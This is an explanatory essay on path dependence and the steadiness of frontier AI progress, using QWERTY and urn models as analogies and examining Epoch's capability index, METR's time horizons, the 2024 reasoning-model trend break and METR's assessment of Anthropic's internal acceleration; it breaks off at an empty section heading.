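# Stability and Path Dependence in Frontier AI Progress and Model Releases

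## What do stability and path dependence mean for AI progress?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the leading systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company trains one by running a very large calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit data. The total amount of calculation is called training compute. Researchers then measure the model's capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. Some models are released to the public or paying customers, some go only to chosen partners (limited access), and some stay unreleased, so that only the company's staff may use them. The public record of AI progress therefore reflects both how fast capability improves and when companies choose to reveal it.

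Forecasts often assume that AI capability will keep rising at its recent rate and that new models will keep arriving at about the usual intervals. The rival view, path dependence, is that the pace of progress and the timing of releases depend on particular earlier choices (a training method, an investment, a decision to hold a model back) and could easily have been different. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that much of the public disagreement about AI's future comes from beliefs about how technology changes over long periods, more than from technical facts about the machines. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, counts path dependence among the social mechanisms that could make AI's course branch or reverse, and criticises scenario writers who extend present trends as though society would not push back. Both papers give conceptual reasons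 to doubt that these trends will continue steadily, but neither measures how steady they have been.

"Stable" can describe a steady trend or an equilibrium, and the two are easily confused. A trend is steady if improvement continues at a constant rate on a stated scale. The same history can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. If the longest task a model can finish goes from 1 hour to 2, then 4, then 8 in successive half-years, the doubling time is constant while the gain in hours keeps growing. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by departing alone. Suppose five companies each release a model every quarter because any one of them would lose customers by waiting. They are in equilibrium even if their models are improving faster every year. Conversely, a trend can stay steady for a decade while the companies behind it keep changing their plans,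 if the speed-ups and slow-downs happen to cancel out.

### A keyboard, a road and an urn

A process is path dependent when its later course depends on earlier events, even after the immediate causes of those events are gone. The economic historian Paul David brought the idea to a wide audience in economics with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), in which he asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard spells QWERTYUIOP when nothing in the engineering of a computer requires it.

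His story begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who built a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, so Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took on the machine and finished the layout. By 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival inventors had meanwhile built machines without typebars, which removed the reason for the layout. Some of these machines had a more sensible keyboard, with ten letters on the home row that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typebar-free machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

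The change came from typists, who began touch typing late in the 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. David identifies three features that then entrenched QWERTY. First, a machine was worth more to an office if typists knew its keys, and a layout was worth more to a typist if offices owned the machines. Second, each new user therefore made QWERTY cheaper to use for the next one. Third, typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could change theirs for little money, so manufacturers adapted their machines to typists' habits. AI has plausible counterparts, such as chips, software and staff that all suit one way of training models, but whether these constrain later choices as strongly as typing habits did is an empirical question.

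In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) described the general mechanism as increasing returns, where the payoff from an option rises with the number of people who have already chosen it. He imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both, but one side gets ahead by chance, more drivers join it, and soon everyone drives there. Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences alone, and a small payment to individual drivers would not get them to switch afterwards.

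Puffert's survey *Path dependence* gives a numerical example. Half of all adopters prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. At the start, each person's favourite is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 8. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value. At first everyone chooses their favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls at random. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its lead is worth more than the 2 points by which some people prefer B, so everyone chooses A from then on.

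A's lead is a random walk that ends at plus or minus 20. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) derives the gambler's ruin formulas, which give the odds. From a level start, each technology wins half the time, after an average of 20 × 20 = 400 adoptions. If early luck puts A 10 ahead, its chance of taking the whole market rises to (10 + 20)/40, or three in four, although its natural appeal hasn't changed. If popularity instead makes a technology more expensive, as it does for hydroelectric power when the good dam sites run out, the barriers in Arthur's model push the lead back towards the middle, and early luck averages out.

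A simpler example of the same thing is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each draw takes a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, and the draws continue forever. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the second is red with probability 2/3, and if that is red too, the third is red with probability 3/4. Half of all such urns therefore start with three draws of the same colour. After three reds, the urn holds four reds and one black, so it is 80 percent red, and the chance that red is the majority in the long run is 15/16.

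The urn does settle down. Once it holds 100 balls, one more draw moves the share by less than one percentage point, and at 1,000 balls by less than a tenth of a point. About 95 percent of the urns that hold 80 reds among their first 100 balls will finish with a red share somewhere between 72 and 87 percent. But where they settle is a matter of chance. As Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, explains, the final share of an urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Anyone who saw only the last thousand draws of one urn would report a beautifully stable process. They would be right about that urn and wrong to expect the same share from the next. (Where the advantage of the leading colour grows without limit, as in the stronger urn to which David compares the keyboard market, one colour's share goes all the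 way to 100 percent.)

A small change to the rule removes the permanent effect of the early draws. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour, the share always returns to one half eventually, whatever the early draws were. Pemantle notes that many people find this hard to believe. But with those numbers the expected imbalance halves only when the count of draws has grown by a factor of about 10^150, so on any human timescale the early draws still decide the share. A forecaster looking five years ahead therefore has to consider how fast the effect of early events fades, as well as whether it fades.

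Economists say a process is locked in when it has settled into one of its possible outcomes and will not leave without an outside shock. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) describes a locked-in system as being in the region around a stable equilibrium. Such shocks do occur, and the paper's example is microwave transmission, which from the 1950s undermined the regulatory arrangements of the American telephone industry and eventually helped bring about the break-up of AT&T. A locked-in outcome may be the best available, as good as any other, or one that everybody regrets.

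### What survives the dispute over QWERTY

David's original keyboard story did claim that QWERTY was the worse layout. He cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing tests, the ergonomic studies and the early competition among keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Puffert, who once worked as David's research assistant and mostly takes his side, concedes much of this, including that the experiments behind the dramatic claims were dubious. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent, while the usability expert Donald Norman puts it closer to 10 percent. Their claim that switching would cost more than it gained appears to stand.

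Another paper, *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), finds that the layout was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have managed in 1873. This is evidence against the idea that QWERTY was a silly accident. It is also an example of path dependence, since the layout remained in use after the jamming problem went away.

Liebowitz and Margolis raise a broader objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, about which cases would count as important. They accept that early choices have lasting effects, as they do in any economy with durable equipment, laws or skills. They also accept that people often regret a choice that nobody could have known was wrong. But they doubt that remediable error occurs, where someone knows of a better option that would repay the full cost of switching and the market still doesn't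 switch. They wrote that nobody had convincingly documented a case, and they reason that somebody will take up a known improvement because it is a chance to make money.

In one of Arthur's own examples, technology A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. Each newcomer compares current payoffs and picks A, so A wins permanently. Over 100 adopters, A yields a total of 1,450, where B would have yielded 1,750. But if somebody owned B, they could match A's starting payoff by paying the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, 90 in all. After thirty adoptions B is ahead without help, and the owner can recover the money from later customers. Lock-in to A therefore requires that nobody can both foresee these payoffs and profit from them. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for experimental markets that stuck with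 an inferior product and found none. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they concluded that the problem exists mainly in economic theory and hardly at all in actual markets.

But foresight does not always help. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) points out that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in stronger. Puffert also describes a case that looks much worse than the keyboard. British railways kept hauling coal in tiny, antiquated wagons until the industry was nationalised after the Second World War. One historian estimates that replacing the wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and yielded a social return of about 24 percent a year. But collieries and other traders owned the wagons, the rules protected them, and no railway could save much until most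 owners had switched. Even this case may not meet the critics' standard, because no one has worked out what changing the rules would have cost.

Most of this dispute is about whether history leaves us with something worse than we could have had, which doesn't matter for forecasting AI. A forecaster needs to know whether history determines which outcome we get, and the critics concede that it can. If chance picked between two equally good training methods, nobody would be worse off, but AI could still develop quite differently depending on which one was picked.

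### Three responses to a disturbance

One way to test whether a process depends on its past is to observe it after a disturbance. For AI, that could be a chip shortage, a failed training run or a voluntary halt. Afterwards, progress can return to its earlier trend, stay a constant distance from it, or move further and further away from it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's single scale for many benchmarks, rises about 14 points a year. If an index rising 14 points a year stood at 100 and all progress stopped for six weeks, it would miss a gain of 14 × 6/52, or about 1.6 points. Without the halt, it would have reached 101.6 when work resumed and 115.6 a year later. The table compares the three responses with this path without a halt. In the case of moving away, the halt is also assumed to cut the later slope by a tenth, to 12.6 points a year.

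| Response | Gain in the year after the halt | Index at the end of that year | Gap to the old line | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old line | 15.6 | 115.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays shifted | 14.0 | 114.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Moves away | 12.6 | 112.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |

To return to its old line within a year, the index would have to rise about 11 percent faster than usual. That could happen if the halt stopped only training while chips and ideas kept accumulating. The index stays shifted if the lost work is never made up, so that everything afterwards arrives six weeks late. Economists call this kind of lingering effect hysteresis and, as Liebowitz and Margolis note, have used the term mostly to explain persistent unemployment. The gap widens if the halt damages the means of making progress, for example if customers leave, revenue falls and the next model gets less compute.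 The index can also move away from the old line upwards. If researchers had spent the six weeks finding a better method that raised the slope by a tenth, the index would be back at the old line in a little over a year and above it from then on.

If you add a handful of black balls, the urns behave in the same three ways. In an urn that gains some of both colours at each draw, the share of black balls drifts back to a half. In the simple urn, the expected share stays at its new level. In the urn where the leading colour's advantage keeps growing, the extra balls can change which colour wins if you add them at the wrong moment.

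This test has two difficulties. First, the gaps start small. After a year, only 1.6 points separate a full return from a permanent shift, so if any one model's score is uncertain by a couple of points, nobody could tell which had happened. A change of slope becomes visible in time, but a small constant shift may never become visible. Second, the old line is a guess about how progress would have gone without the halt, and there is no such line to return to if progress was not steady beforehand.

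### Four things that may depend on history

"AI progress" is also too broad to test as a whole. History might affect how fast AI improves, which abilities come first, who leads, and the customs companies follow when releasing models. Any of these can be stable while others are not.

Railways are a good example of path dependence. George Stephenson took the distance between the rails, 4 feet 8.5 inches, from the horse-drawn coal tramway where he had learned his trade. According to Puffert, over half the world's railways still use this gauge, though many railway engineers today would choose a wider one if they could start afresh. Meanwhile, trains on that gauge went from walking pace to 300 kilometres an hour. A chart of their speed would show impressive progress, but not that the gauge was a historical accident.

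The futurist Ray Kurzweil makes a similar distinction for technology in general. As Fisher and Severini describe it, he expects each technology to rise and level off in an S-shaped curve, while the succession of technologies keeps the overall trend going. If he is right, the pace of progress could be predictable even though the method driving it at any given moment is not. The distinction between pace and method does not depend on Kurzweil's sweeping version of it, which he extends back to the Big Bang.

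The order in which abilities arrive may depend more on circumstance. The most common design for civilian nuclear reactors came from submarines, and Cold War governments rushed it into use before anyone knew whether it was the best. Engineers then gained more experience with that design than with the others, so it remained the sensible choice. An AI company that trains its models heavily on programming because programmers pay well could likewise become better at programming than at other things, and have more reason each year to continue.

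Market leadership can shift while the technology keeps improving as before. When the video formats Betamax and VHS competed, recording time kept increasing in both. Liebowitz and Margolis record that when Beta reached two hours VHS went to four, and when Beta reached five VHS went to eight. By 1983 Beta's share of world sales had fallen to 12 percent, which they attribute to VHS's longer tapes. Puffert gives weight to research which found that suppliers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. On either account, someone in 1976 could have forecast recording time quite accurately without knowing who would be selling the machines.

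Release customs most resemble Arthur's island. If every company announces a new model within weeks of a rival's, each may have good reason to keep doing so, but a different custom might have held just as firmly had it started first. Here too, a change in release timing can have little effect on the pace of capability. If only one company halts for six weeks while its rivals carry on, the best released model may be barely worse than it would have been, and the industry's trend hardly changes. The company that stopped may still permanently lose customers.

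## How steady has the progress of released models been?

The best released models improved at a nearly constant rate from September 2024 to June 2026, more than twice the average rate of earlier leading models. The speedup came in 2024, around the time OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which they learn to do largely through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers. A lasting change like this in the level or slope of a trend is called a trend break. Most of the evidence for this trend break comes from two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon, and both involve assumptions that affect how steady progress looks.

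### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Any one benchmark is informative for only a short time. Almost every model fails it at first, and within a year or two the leading models all get nearly full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The idea comes from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI explains, it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

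The method gives each model one number, its ability, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve called the logistic curve links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27 percent, one at 150 should score 73 percent, and one at 160 should score 88 percent. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 100 and the same slope, the models at 150 and 160 would both score above 99 percent, too close to tell them apart.

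Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a program starts with all of them at zero and adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (the index now uses Epoch AI's set of 41). This method can compare two models even if they have no benchmark in common. If an old model and a middling one both have scores on an easy test, and the middling model and a new one both have scores on a hard test, then the middling model's two scores show how much harder the hard test is, which puts the old and new models on the same scale.

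Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Its unit is arbitrary too. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 150. A gain of 14 points is therefore 70 percent of the gap between those two models.

The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any straight-line rise in ability over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption in the method. But the straightness does depend on the logistic curve, which determines what counts as an equal step at the bottom and the top of the scale. A different curve could stretch the top of the scale, and the same scores would then show progress accelerating.

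The index also relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI adds that developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make some models look more capable than they are.

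Perfect scores cause a more technical problem because the logistic curve approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. No finite ability corresponds to a perfect score, so an analyst may have to replace it with a slightly lower one. The choice of replacement matters because the curve uses the logarithm of the odds, which is 4.6 for a score of 99 percent and 6.9 for 99.9 percent. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch rebuilt the index to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. In November, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new version depends on this choice.

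### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time a task takes a skilled person. It collects tasks from software engineering and research, and records or estimates this time for each one. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits another logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls as the human time gets longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.

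For example, suppose a model succeeds on 90 percent of tasks that take people five minutes, half of those that take an hour and 10 percent of those that take twelve hours. Its time horizon is one hour, though the model itself may finish much sooner. On the same curve, the horizon for 80 percent reliability would be only about 12 minutes.

The choice of success rate can affect whether a new model appears ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was slightly above METR's trend at a 50 percent success rate. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was on the trend or slightly below it at 80 percent. Even at 50 percent, the gap from the trend was well within the margin of error.

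METR's first dataset, published in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 onwards. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The table gives both versions' estimates, with METR's confidence intervals where it published them. The last column converts each doubling time into growth per year.

| Version | Period | Doubling time | Interval | Growth per year |
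|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | from 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6-fold |
| First | from 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6-fold |
| 1.1 | from 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9-fold |
| First | from 2024 | 109 days | – | 10-fold |
| 1.1 | from 2024 | 89 days | – | 17-fold |

In both versions of METR's estimates, growth looks faster the later you start. It also looks faster in version 1.1 than in the first version over the same period, mostly because the tasks changed. METR's estimates for two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and it calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The two versions' intervals for growth from 2023 onwards overlap, so they don't contradict each other, but a forecaster who switched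 from the first version to version 1.1 would expect 6.9-fold growth in a year instead of 4.6-fold.

The longest tasks are the weakest part of the measure. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only 5 of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. In version 1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is one doubling every 151 days. If people could do the long tasks so much faster than estimated that Opus 4.5's horizon was only 160 minutes, the doubling time would be 179 days, and the horizon would still have grown about 46-fold.

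METR's suite also has too few hard tasks. Its interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under 3 hours to over 12, and METR said in January 2026 that the latest models could already do most of the tasks in the suite. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the range of the available tasks, so METR has to extrapolate it from the fitted curve.

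### The trend break of 2024

Models rank in mostly the same order on the two measures. Ho and colleagues found that scores on their scale explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. They described the frontier's rise as linear, at 0.55 of their original units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. METR also reported one smooth trend at first.

Epoch AI now fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, using only those that set a new record for their type (13 reasoning models and 10 others). Using data from 1 September 2026, it finds that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, while the best of the other models had gained 6.

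Progress along the reasoning line has been steady. All 13 models are within 2.2 points of it, or about eight weeks of progress. The record rose by 13.4 points in the eleven months up to GPT-5 and by 12.5 points in the ten months after it, so the pace shows little sign of having changed. But the individual steps were uneven, with new records coming 16 to 104 days apart and raising the index by 0.3 to 6 points.

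Some of this smoothness comes from how Epoch chooses the models. A series of records can only go up, so it leaves out disappointing releases. The dates are also release dates, so they give no information about models that companies did not release. Each score is also uncertain. The 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5, the last of the 13, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to almost half a year's progress.

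The other models' progress looks much less steady year by year. In the same table, GPT-4 has 126.2 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus has 126.5 almost a year later, which is practically no progress. A year after that, GPT-4.5 reached 137.6, a gain of 11 points without the new kind of reasoning. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a flat year with a fast one. The contrast may be exaggerated, because GPT-4's score is especially uncertain (its interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1). But if the flat year was real, reasoning models cannot account for all of the speed-up.

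Reasoning models stand out more clearly when compared with other models released at the same time. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the other models, scored 135.2. Their intervals don't overlap. Stretching the scale could not reverse their order, so o1's lead is stronger evidence of a break than the difference in slopes.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that progress accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. It also found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Progress may have sped up before reasoning models arrived, but the April date may also be an artefact of the fit. Epoch's two current lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, and the reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the other in February 2024. Any fit that forces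 the two lines to meet will therefore tend to date the acceleration several months too early.

The measures also give different rates of progress since the break. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, whereas METR's version 1.1 gives 89 days from 2024 onwards. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same period, and the conversion is approximate.

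### Testing eight curves on four measures

An acceleration in progress could be a sudden break or a gradual speed-up with no particular event behind it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared these possibilities on four measures.

| Measure | What it covers | First forecast made from data up to | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Strong |
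| METR's time horizon (logarithm) | Software and research tasks | January 2024 | Strong |
| Combined maths index | School competition to research-level problems | September 2024 | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Writing machine-learning code in five attempts | January 2025 | None |

The study fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, so that both the level and the slope could differ. A third could bend once, at whatever date fit the data best. Four others steepened gradually, at different rates. The last was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a specific date and represents a technological singularity.

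A more flexible curve almost always fits past data better, so Epoch tested the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. For its own index, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how badly the curve predicted later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ended. This method, called expanding-window validation, resembles what a forecaster does. Epoch tested predictions for the next model and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had decided in advance that the six-month predictions would count most.

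Epoch also prepared the data in four ways to check whether the result depended on which models it counted. One version used only record-setting models. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two recorded the best score available on each day, and one of them filled in the days between records with a sloping line, because otherwise more frequent releases could look like faster improvement. It then dropped individual models, or a tenth of the days at a time, to see whether that changed which curve did best. The main conclusions held in all of these checks.

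Across the first three measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models jumped ahead by a fixed amount and then improved about two to three times as fast. But on any single measure, several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate.

Whether progress follows two straight lines or a smooth curve matters for path dependence. If it follows two lines, the pace changed because a particular method arrived, and might have stayed slow for longer if nobody had found it. If it follows a smooth curve, the pace was rising anyway, and reasoning models were just the form the increase took. The reasoning line is straight up to June 2026, which favours two lines, although uncertainty in the scores could easily hide a slight upward curve. Even if there are two lines, "reasoning" may not be exactly the right label for the change, because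 Epoch AI notes that within a few months companies also began using more reinforcement learning and letting models do much more calculation for each answer. We can't tell from these trends which of those changes sped up progress.

The three measures that sped up are not independent of each other either. The maths index shares some of its benchmarks with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and all three focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have tried to improve their models in both.

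WeirdML is therefore a useful exception. It also tests programming, but a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't prepared models for these limits. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. One result can't show that the acceleration was confined to a few subjects, but there is little evidence that it extended to work whose quality is hard to check.

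### A forecast from June 2024

Measuring how wrong a forecast based on the old trend would have been requires scores from a single snapshot of the index, because Epoch recalculates every model's score when it adds new results. In an older table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but in the September 2026 table it trails by 153.1 to 153.3. Comparing scores from different tables could therefore show progress or decline that never happened.

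In the September table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 130.0 in June 2024. At the old rate of 6 points a year, the record would have reached about 142 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, almost 21 points higher than this forecast. That gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At the old rate, the record would not have reached 162.5 until late 2029.

About a quarter of the error comes from the jump when reasoning models appeared, and about two thirds from the steeper slope afterwards. The rest is rounding and the scatter of individual models around the lines. A forecaster who foresaw the jump but expected progress to continue at 6 points a year afterwards would still have predicted far too little progress.

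This example gives the forecaster an advantage, because Epoch calculated the rate of 6 points a year partly from models released after June 2024. A line through the five record-setting models available by then rises by 2.3 points a year, which would have given a prediction of about 134 or 135 for June 2026. Someone who looked only at the four months since Claude 3 Opus would have found a rate of 11 points a year and predicted about 152. The forecaster could have defended either rate, or any rate in between, and all of them would have been too low.

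Nobody could have drawn Epoch's two lines in June 2024, because they require sorting models into reasoning models and others, and no company had yet released a reasoning model. Expanding-window validation doesn't remove this advantage of hindsight. It fits each curve without using future scores, but in 2026 Epoch chose which curves to test already knowing that reasoning models had mattered.

The break in the trend took time to recognise, even after the first reasoning models came out. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, within the range expected for that month from Epoch AI's trend line for other models. Only o1, released three months later, was clearly above that range. A line through those two models would have risen by 23 points a year, much faster than the current estimate of 14. By mid-April 2025, four record-setting reasoning models gave a rate of about 16, close to the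 current estimate. By then DeepSeek and Google also had reasoning models, so the label was starting to lose its meaning. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its split is partly a split by date.

### The latest scores

The September table also includes an ordinary pause. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies all released new models between the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and the middle of August, but none beat its score. Epoch's line rises by about 3 points over twelve weeks without a new record. A pause of this length does not necessarily mean that progress is slowing, since the gap between o1 and the next record at the start of 2025 was longer, and the trend afterwards continued as before.

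OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took the lead. According to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, it scored 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores come from a newer fit, in which Sol is about a point higher than in September, so they can't be added directly to the older line. Within the new fit, Astra's lead over Sol, which OpenAI released in July, equals about three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year.

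Astra's lead varies by subject. On mathematics benchmarks alone, it scored a record 170. On software engineering, it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

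## Do unreleased models show a different pace?

Anthropic's unreleased models suggest that the company's progress sped up after October 2025, to perhaps twice its earlier rate. Released models show this less clearly, because a company decides which models to release and when. In November 2026, METR published the results of eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic removed most of the details that would let others check the findings.

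### How a delay changes the public record

Suppose a company finishes a new model every month, and each scores exactly one point higher than the last. The company normally releases each model immediately, but it holds back every model from May to August, then releases its newest one in September.

| Month | Best internal model | Best released model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 101 | 101 |
| April | 103 | 103 |
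| June | 105 | 103 |
| August | 107 | 103 |
| September | 108 | 108 |
| October | 109 | 109 |

The released models show a plateau and then a jump of 5 points, although nothing changed inside the company. They gained 2 points in the six months to August, a third of the true rate, and 6 points in the two months from August to October, three times the true rate. Over the whole period from February to October, their average gain matches the true rate.

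If the company instead makes the delay permanent, so that every model waits four months, the released models rise at one point a month again after the plateau but stay four points behind the internal ones. A delay that keeps growing is harder to detect. If internal progress doubled to 2 points a month while the delay grew by half a month every month, released models would still gain one point a month. After a year, the internal models would be 12 points ahead of the released ones, but outsiders would have seen only a steady trend.

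### METR's eleven weeks of access

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

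The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data Anthropic shared with it. The list includes benchmark scores for internal models, measures of training compute, and how efficiently Anthropic's training methods used that compute over time. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, the amount of code that employees and models wrote, and spending on AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

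Three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, matter most for the trend. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR did not test the models or ask to, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) explains that METR dated models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Using public release dates for the older models and internal dates for the newest ones would have made the newest seem to arrive early and the trend look steeper than it was.

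METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

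### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic joins these to Epoch AI's public data, but few scores connect the two sets, so a point on Anthropic's scale is not the same as a point on Epoch AI's. To check whether progress has sped up, Anthropic fits one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

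METR's main estimate of this ratio is 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), with October 2025 as the dividing date. The line after that date rises by about 29 points a year on Anthropic's scale, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. According to METR in Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

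The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. When METR varied its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, as Brinsa notes. Epoch AI's index has the same weakness.

Adding models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gain, or its models may be less tuned for benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first explanation would make 1.9 an overestimate, while the second could make 1.4 the less reliable figure.

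METR's own judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR had good reason to doubt a large speed-up beforehand, because research tends to yield less as the easy ideas run out, and progress also depends on how fast compute grows.

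The estimate applies to what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a computer program or another model can grade. Models could be improving more slowly at messier work, such as deciding which research question is worth a month's effort. Models are also getting near-perfect scores on more of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the newest ones harder to measure. But METR lists reasons it might be underestimating the speed-up, including signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

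### Why METR credits AI more than compute

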